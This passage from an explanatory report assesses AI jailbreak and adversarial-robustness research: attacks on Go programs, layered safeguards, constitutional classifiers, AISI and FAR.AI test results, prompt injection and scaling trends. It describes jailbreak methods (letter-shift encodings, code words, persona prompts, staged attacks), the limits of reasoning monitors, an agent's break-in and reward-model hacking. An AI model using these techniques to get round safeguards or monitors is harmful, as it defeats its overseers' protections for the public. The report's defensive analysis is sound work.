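| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
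| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work. Each defence often lost to a new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the same ring. People can easily tell a novice how to deal with every variation, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

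The defences still made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker from the arms race needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. But when the defender searched 4,096, the attacker won no more than 4% of games even after further training, whereas the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time at that setting. The defence would be useful if attackers had a limited budget and the defender could always search that deeply.

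In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. Since defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough variety of attacks. Someone would first have to make the search for attacks much more efficient.

### Why progress has been slow

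People who agree about this record can still disagree about funding, because they explain the record differently. One possible explanation is that robustness is very hard to achieve. Finding the worst possible input exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A defender also has to protect against every allowed input, because an attacker needs only one that works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as a kind of progress separate from ordinary performance, because small changes to the input can make even systems with superhuman accuracy do no better than random guessing.

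The Go results partly support this view. If an amateur can learn to handle the ring attack from a short explanation, the problem can't be impossible for every kind of learner, though it may be very hard for neural networks trained in the usual way. People aren't perfectly robust either, as some altered images fool them when they have little time to look.

If this explanation is right, an extra dollar spent on ordinary adversarial training raises the attacker's costs only slightly. A funder who accepts it might prefer long shots, such as training against a varied population of opponents or building defences that update during an attack. If even those seem hopeless, the money should go to limiting the damage when a model fails.

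A conflict between accuracy and robustness would explain why companies don't use existing defences. The loss of accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is large enough to put off many of them. But the conflict can't be absolute, because accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 87.14% to 93.68% while robustness also improved. It also doesn't explain why the defences failed in Go, where there is no fundamental trade-off.

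Developers can still choose to trade ordinary accuracy against robustness. RobustBench lists a combination of a robust and an ordinary network that scores 95.23% on ordinary images and 68.06% under attack. Compared with the robustness record holder, it gains 1.6 points of ordinary accuracy and gives up 5.7 points of robustness. If the loss of ordinary performance is the main obstacle to deployment, a grant that halves this loss could do more good than one that raises the robustness record, because a company might then deploy a defence it already has. It also makes sense to start where the loss is small, as in Redwood's filter, which could reject a sentence and have another generated.

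Schwinn and colleagues mostly blame the way researchers worked. In their view, the field rewarded better benchmark scores without checking them properly, so people kept inventing defences that only looked strong and gave later researchers nothing to build on. This explains the 50 broken defences very well but the leaderboard less well, because progress on CIFAR-10 slowed after 2020 even though researchers by then had a clear goal and a standard set of attacks. Tseng's team also tested its defences rigorously and still couldn't make them work.

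Better evaluation may be worth funding even if it doesn't speed up progress, because it keeps money away from defences that don't work. Suppose ten research groups each want $500,000 to develop a defence, and only two of the defences would survive a competent attack. Funding all ten wastes $4 million. Having an expert attack each one first, at $50,000 per defence, would cost $500,000. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outsiders to do such work on language models, because the models are expensive to run and attacks take a lot of effort. Grants could plausibly fill this gap.

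They also want researchers to study simpler problems. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only after one hidden input. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists, and nobody would have to judge whether an answer was harmful. They acknowledge that success on such puzzles may not transfer to real systems. People found some of the simplest ways past leading models' safeguards by rewording requests, and automated attacks had missed them.

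Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about language models in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. On CIFAR-10, researchers agree on what counts as a mistake and how much an attacker may change an image, but a jailbreak can be any text. Even people have trouble judging whether the dangerous instructions a model gives in response would work. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge, but that model makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack.

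Attacks on language models are also harder to search for, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do, so a defence may survive an automated attack only because the attack was weak. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but argue that this is mostly progress on average-case failures. Most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They warn that another decade of work could achieve little.

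They suggest that research should continue, but that each project should aim either to expose a real weakness where the potential harm is clear, or to make measurable progress on a narrow, well-defined problem. A funder could apply the same rule to grant proposals. The riskiest use of extra money would be another general defence against "harmful" outputs, tested only on attacks that its inventors chose.

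Language models may be easier to protect than image classifiers. An image classifier has to give the right answer for every photograph and can't refuse, but a chatbot never needs to give instructions for a biological weapon. Rando and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. But a separate filter can read what a language model writes and block it, whereas an image classifier's one-word answer gives a filter almost nothing to check. Schwinn and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the field, see the strong early results of such filters as a new opportunity for defenders.

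## What safeguards on deployed language models have changed

Companies have put such filters around some of their most capable models since 2025, and outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking them. Whether the results show that robustness is tractable depends on the goal. Nobody has built a model that no input can break, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025. But a developer may only need a system that takes more effort to break than attackers will put in, and some companies have made real progress toward that.

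Under the second goal, speed matters as well as difficulty. Suppose a jailbreak costs $C$ dollars to find, earns a criminal $v$ dollars a day, and lasts $T$ days before the developer blocks it. It is worth finding only if

$$vT>C$$

A criminal who spends 5,000 dollars finding a jailbreak that earns 1,000 dollars a day makes a profit if it works for a month, but loses money if it is blocked after three days. Blocking jailbreaks ten times faster therefore deters this criminal as much as making them ten times more expensive to find. Faster blocking does much less against a terrorist, who may need answers for only one afternoon.

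### How the layers work

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and helped find the attacks on KataGo, described the usual layers of safeguards in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The first layer is refusal training. Some developers only show the model examples of requests to accept and refuse. OpenAI also trains a second model to attack the first, then trains the first to resist. Gleave finds that the best models have become harder to jailbreak even with every other safeguard switched off. The attacks that still work often resemble social engineering. An attacker might claim to be a licensed scientist, or tell the model that the word "no" is deeply offensive in their culture.

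Input and output classifiers are separate models that read the request and the answer and block harmful ones. They catch many cases where an attacker has gotten the main model to comply. But they are usually smaller than the main model, so they may not understand disguised text that the main model can read. Attackers could once get past them by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

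Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect disguised harmful requests. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can check this text without showing it to the user. Gleave's team can usually jailbreak a model, but finds it very hard to stop the model from discussing the harmful plan in its reasoning. Gleave's first choice of safeguard would be a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. The second would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves the decision and gives the monitor more to read.

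This layer depends on models continuing to reason openly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports tests of whether a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 1.3% of cases when the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. This is still rare, but an attacker who could reliably get a model to make its reasoning look innocent would remove much of the monitor's benefit.

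The last safeguards are account measures, such as the bans in Greenblatt's plan. Resellers make bans less effective, so Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, which banned customers would lose. Monitoring accounts also shows the company which jailbreaks people are using. It can then quickly and cheaply retrain a separate classifier to resist them, whereas retraining the main model is slow.

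Adding layers of safeguards helps less than it would if the layers failed independently. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% get through. But if an attack that fools one layer has a 60% chance of fooling the next, 7.2% get through. Attackers can also target the layers one at a time. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, a 2025 attack of this kind, called STACK, succeeded 71% of the time on catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks never did.

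### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers wrote a "constitution" describing harmful and acceptable content, and used it to generate large amounts of training data. They trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check the answer while the model writes it. If a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

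The original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in a private code, such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer is unlikely to decode it, so the researchers built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

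To compare designs, they offered bounties for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as many important details as an unprotected model's answer. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
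|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Attackers had found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each.

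The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the falling rates suggest. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the older one, attackers would on average have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties and questions also changed between tests. The bounty hunters found no fully universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

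The saving in computing cost is much clearer. The final version starts with a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the main model's internal activity whether the text is harmful:

$$p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is a list of numbers recording the model's activity at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model computes $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one 27-billion-parameter model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that it doesn't block a harmless answer because of one odd word.

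The probe sends only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The earlier two-stage version ran a small classifier on all traffic, using about a third as much compute as the full one, and sent about 10% on to the full classifier. It therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. The probe reduces this to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

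The final version refused 0.05% of queries. That is a large improvement on the 0.38% reported in 2025, but a smaller one on the 0.073% refused by the researchers' own copy of the older design. In either case, making the model robust reduces its usefulness far less than it does for image classifiers, which lose several percentage points of accuracy. The defence is now practical for companies to use, at least for a few narrow subjects.

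These tests also address some of the complaints of Rando and colleagues. The attackers had a narrow goal and a financial reason to succeed, and the answers they obtained were judged against those of an unprotected model. However, language models still did the judging, and only Anthropic can repeat the tests on the same system.

### How long experts need

AISI provides a useful check because it breaks the safeguards on several companies' systems. Its trends report compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Breaking one took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. Breaking the other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, describes a single model that took about five hours to break for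 biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

More recent results on cyberattacks are less encouraging. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises OpenAI's system card for the successor model, which reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, even though OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI had reported. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skills.

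A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours is a serious obstacle for most people, since AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But only one person has to do the work, and they can sell the result. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400, or $14 each for 100 buyers. The obstacle is much greater if the company notices the jailbreak and blocks it before many people have used it.

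Automation could also reduce the effort needed to jailbreak a model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a system that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but gave a recipe after a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

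CybersecAsia reports that soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought it back with an updated classifier that the company said blocked the exploit more than 99% of the time. Known exploits may be easy to fix, but developers can fix them only after someone finds and reports them.

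### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the first systematic comparison of different companies' safeguards. The researchers tested the flagship models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three were ways of presenting the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill gaps in a fictional technical manual. The others could strengthen an attack, for example by adding a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message.

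The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so the team tested a sample. It drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request. One experienced attacker then designed another 500, pairing techniques that tend to work well together.

The team tried these attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for dangerous technical information without stating a purpose, and half made the harmful intent plain. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. It then tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, again requiring success on half. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in a domain.

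| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement also puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone at $24. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok worked in at least one domain. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so the two leading companies' results were not limited to one release.

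The difference between companies is too large for measurement error to explain, but a test in which no attack works does not show that all attacks fail. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

The 75% threshold was also stricter than it looks. When the team checked its automated graders against human labels, the graders had missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But they could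 explain part of the drop from ten to none in Grok 4.5.

The most important limitation is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because these cost too much to run on such a scale. The $14,000 also doesn't include hiring an expert. The leaderboard tests turned up no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had developed one in six hours, which would cost $1,200 at $200 an hour. The results aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI had updated its safeguards in between, but they show why $14,000 should not be treated as the price of breaking a model regardless of method.

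Other tests show that adaptive attacks can get past some safeguards. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resistance to two sets of fixed attacks and to PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to get past another. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on the fixed attacks but 20 on PAIR. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 both scored 99 and 97 on the fixed attacks, but Grok 4.1 scored 38 on PAIR and GPT-5 scored 75. Claude-4.5 scored 96 on PAIR. In September 2026, FAR.AI used an adaptive attack on the project memory of Qoder CLI, a coding tool, and got the tool to help with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

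The leaderboard also didn't measure whether the dangerous answers were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less competent. In Cunningham's tests, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which this effect disappears in more capable models, so a developer can't count on it for protection.

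### Where defence now has the advantage

Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and mostly argued that attackers would keep winning. But in the interview, Gleave said that when attackers seek detailed, multi-turn help with harmful requests, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

This is because an attacker only has to change one answer to fool an image classifier, but to get useful help with a weapon from a language model, they need the model to understand a harmful aim and pursue it for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. Each part of the conversation gives the company another chance to catch the attack, as each query did in Greenblatt's plan.

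Gleave's change of mind deserves some weight because it goes against a long-held position and follows direct experience of attacking these systems. But it is limited, since Gleave said that a determined expert could still find universal jailbreaks in the leading models, typically within weeks, and that current defences probably wouldn't stop a nation state or a rich criminal gang. AISI's cyber jailbreaks took only hours, so weeks may be too long an estimate outside the best-defended subjects.

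Defence is easier when a company can refuse any request close to a dangerous topic without losing much. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic loses little by annoying a few people who are curious about sake. It can't restrict programming as broadly, because coding is a major source of revenue and much legitimate work looks like an attack. When one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help.

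Open-weight models are a further exception, because anyone who downloads one can remove most of its safeguards.

### Prompt injection

Most of these results are weak evidence about resistance to prompt injection. A model could do very well on all these tests and still follow an instruction hidden in an email. Timm and colleagues attacked the models directly as users, and the models had no web pages to read or tools to control. Anthropic's bounty hunters sought weapons information, and AISI's comparisons of expert time also concerned malicious users.

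The usual layers are also less suited to the problem. A classifier can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent no matter who asks for them, but forwarding an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it forwarded. After the podcast's host had a Claude assistant write to Gleave, Gleave was tempted to reply with a request for the most embarrassing email the host had ever sent. Such a request might not trigger a filter designed to stop terrorists. Banning accounts wouldn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need one.

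Attackers can also succeed with a method that rarely works. If hidden text on a web page makes one assistant in 100 leak its user's inbox, and 50,000 assistants read the page, 500 people are victims. Cunningham's team could treat a method that got answers to only two of the team's eight questions as a minor problem, but a company can't treat 500 leaked inboxes that way.

One defence is to train models to rank their instructions by source, so that a user's request overrides anything in a web page. Models don't yet do this reliably. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes give a tool's output more authority than the user. A developer can also limit the damage from an attack by requiring the user's approval before an assistant sends a message or spends money. This works even if the model is fooled, as long as the user carefully reads what they are approving, but it makes the assistant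 less convenient.

In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI to test attacks on agents, the models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. The competition covered a range of harmful requests, so it isn't a direct measure of prompt injection, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as agents get smarter. A funder shouldn't assume that progress on jailbreaks has carried over to agents.

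### Research or adoption

FAR.AI argues that the remaining problem is mostly getting existing defences adopted. It says in its announcement that every weakness the leaderboard exposed belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that closing the gaps needs no scientific breakthrough. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. AISI likewise concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

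Developers differ in how urgently they treat jailbreaks. When Gleave's team reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, the developer said that fixing it was not on its roadmap. Another treated the same kind of result as an emergency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

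The case for adoption is strongest if attackers can choose between models. If several models could help equally well with an attack, the attacker pays only the cost of breaking the weakest:

$$C_{\text{attacker}}=\min(C_1,C_2,\ldots,C_n)$$

By the leaderboard's estimates, raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 would leave this minimum at $58, while bringing Grok and Gemini up to $14,000 would raise it more than 200-fold. But if only the most capable model can help with a particular attack, an attacker has to break that model, so improving its safeguards is worth more.

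Research still deserves some of the credit for the safeguards companies can now adopt. The first constitutional classifiers were too expensive and refused too often, and experiments with exchange classifiers and probes fixed both problems. Older work on adversarial examples contributed testing practices more than ready-made defences. Cunningham and colleagues cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* when they warn that attackers adapt to each new defence. OpenAI also uses a form of adversarial training in which an attacking model competes against a defending one.

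Companies also can't simply buy the protection they lack. If every company adopted the best current safeguards, publicly known jailbreaks would be much less useful, but AISI could still break those safeguards. Researchers don't yet know how to block cyberattacks without also blocking defenders, or how to train models on enough long conversations to make them reliable in every one. Independent researchers also lack good collections of harmless requests that safeguards wrongly refuse.

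Philanthropists can help with adoption without paying for a company's engineers. They can fund public comparisons like the leaderboard, and an independent organisation that receives jailbreak reports, passes them to every affected developer and publishes how long each takes to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose such a clearing house, modelled on one that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Grants for new jailbreak defences should meet a higher standard. The defence should work against adaptive attacks that existing safeguards don't stop, or provide similar protection at a cost more developers would accept.

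## What each view of scale implies for research

A new defence can work well and still be a poor use of a grant, if models would have become robust without it. Companies are already paying for larger and more capable models, so a safety funder has to judge how much robustness will come with them. There are three main views:

1. The scale view: models become robust as they get larger and more capable, without any work aimed at robustness.
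2. The research view: models can become robust, but only through work aimed at robustness.
3. The permanence view: models never become fully robust, however large they get and however much research people do.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since robustness would still count as solved if an attacker could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

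These odds are about when robustness arrives and don't distinguish between causes. The 20% includes both a sudden insight and gradual progress alongside capabilities. The 45% includes both systems that become robust just by becoming more general and research that companies pay for once they have more to lose. So the odds don't show how likely FAR.AI thought the scale view was. Only the 35% matches a single view, and only roughly, because attackers might always be able to cause small failures but never a catastrophe.

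### What size alone does

Hendrycks and Woodside rejected the view that scaling would make models robust in 2022. They wrote that robustness is "barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning general improvements in AI, and that no affordable amount of scaling would achieve it, even against very simple attackers. No model could match people's robustness at reading handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning.

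Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI then tested the idea on language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to sort text, for instance to tell spam from ordinary email. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose a few meaningless tokens to add to the text.

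Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was picking the longer of two words.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models learned more from each example, but they needed more compute overall because each example took more compute to process. Their robustness also carried over better to small changes in the attack. After training on attacks at the end of a text, large models resisted most attacks inserted slightly earlier, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks at the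 start of the text. In these experiments, size mostly made dedicated training more effective, which fits the research view better than the scale view.

Making a model more capable can make it easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. The attacks used ready-made jailbreak templates, such as asking the model to play a character who never refuses, with up to ten attempts per request. The templates worked on 50% of harmful requests after the model had learned from example conversations, 67% after it had learned from preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

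Commercial models don't improve steadily either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three Anthropic models with the same two automated attacks. The attacks had a success rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, but 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

A model's vulnerability to prompt injection seems to depend more on which company trained it than on how capable it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on a hard science test were slightly more robust, but with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance.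 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones were more robust. Size may therefore help when the training is similar, though Anthropic may also have put more safety work into its best model.

### Attackers get more capable too

The best evidence for the scale view comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models and had them try to jailbreak others, in more than 600 pairings. Attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a typical target, the results fit the formula

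$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.79,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The formula gives these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
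| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |

Jailbreaks nearly disappear if attackers stay at 60% while models improve to 90%, but nothing changes if attackers improve equally. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect human attackers to become less effective as models overtake them, but warn that each more capable open model puts existing systems at greater risk. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker's AI system may never be far behind its target.

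This is less encouraging for misalignment than for misuse. In misalignment, the attacker is the system in training and its target is the reward model, so the attacker also gets more capable. If a company trains a large system with a small, cheap reward model, the attacker has the advantage from the start.

Four early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect heavy safety training is the reason. At least one of the four had apparently received adversarial training, and the Llama 2 models were known for refusing some harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the usual trend, which suggests that changes in training can make a company's models less robust even as they become more capable.

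### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, so the robustness tax is mainly the extra time and compute.

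More reasoning also made the model harder for people to attack, but the gain was smaller. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Of the attacks that had succeeded at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

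Longer reasoning barely helped when an attacking model could freely reword harmful requests. In one case, the attacker turned a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a request to compare online privacy tools, where the answer could serve either purpose. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to poor reasoning. Even an hour of reasoning can't establish who is asking, and the developer still has to decide which general information the model may give.

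Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same split in open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of the limit.

Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can backfire if attackers are able to read it. If every token has the same independent chance $p$ of revealing something dangerous, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal it at least once is

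$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries an independent one-in-10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The harm from a failure depends on the attack. A model may consider an injected instruction in its reasoning and then rightly ignore it, but if the reasoning contains a secret password, anyone who can read the reasoning has the password.

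Longer reasoning also seems to work best in models that are already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports this pattern and finds that differences in model size don't explain it. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini.

Hendrycks and Woodside's claim therefore still looks about right for model size alone. It looks too pessimistic about reasoning models with clear rules to follow, which did not exist when they made it. But even for these models, dedicated training seems to determine how much a model gains from longer reasoning.

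### The slope test

FAR.AI proposed measuring how fast capability and robustness each improve as models get more compute. The gap between typical and worst-case performance grows if robustness improves more slowly than capability, stays the same if they improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster.

FAR.AI suggested that image leaderboards could give a first indication. Between 2018 and 2024, the error rate of RobustBench's record holders fell from 12.86% to 6.32% on ordinary small photographs, and from 55.96% to 26.29% under attack. The gap between the two shrank from 43 percentage points to 20, but because both error rates roughly halved, attacked photographs still caused a little over four times as many errors as ordinary ones. Whether the gap narrowed therefore depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The figures also can't isolate the effect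 of scale, since researchers designed these networks to be robust.

Howe and colleagues used a version of the test that compares attack with defence. They measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how this changes as the developer spends more on adversarial training. If $A$ is the attacker's compute and $D$ the developer's, a straight line on a logarithmic chart means that

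$$A=kD^{\,b}$$

where $b$ is the slope and $k$ is a constant. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double their spending whenever the developer does. At a slope of 0.5, a developer who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. The slope was below 1 at every model size in the study, so attackers had the advantage.

However, the same spending on defence also tended to be more effective in larger models. Suppose that model size $N$ multiplies the attacker's cost by $N^c$. The table uses an invented slope of $b=0.5$ to show the effect of increasing the developer's defence spending.

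| Defence compute | Attack compute, same model size | Model grows equally, $c=0.3$ | Model grows equally, $c=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 251 |

If $c=0.3$, attackers keep their advantage, because their costs still grow more slowly than the developer's. If $c=0.7$, the developer eventually gains the advantage, even though the slope for any one model is only 0.5. Howe and colleagues think this could happen if the trend they found continues, but their models were far smaller than today's best, and most of them only classified text.

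The test also ignores how often each side has to repeat its work. A developer does adversarial training once, and it protects every copy of the model. In Howe's study, the attacker has to spend compute again on each new text, which makes a slope below 1 less alarming than it sounds. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on many requests without repeating the search.

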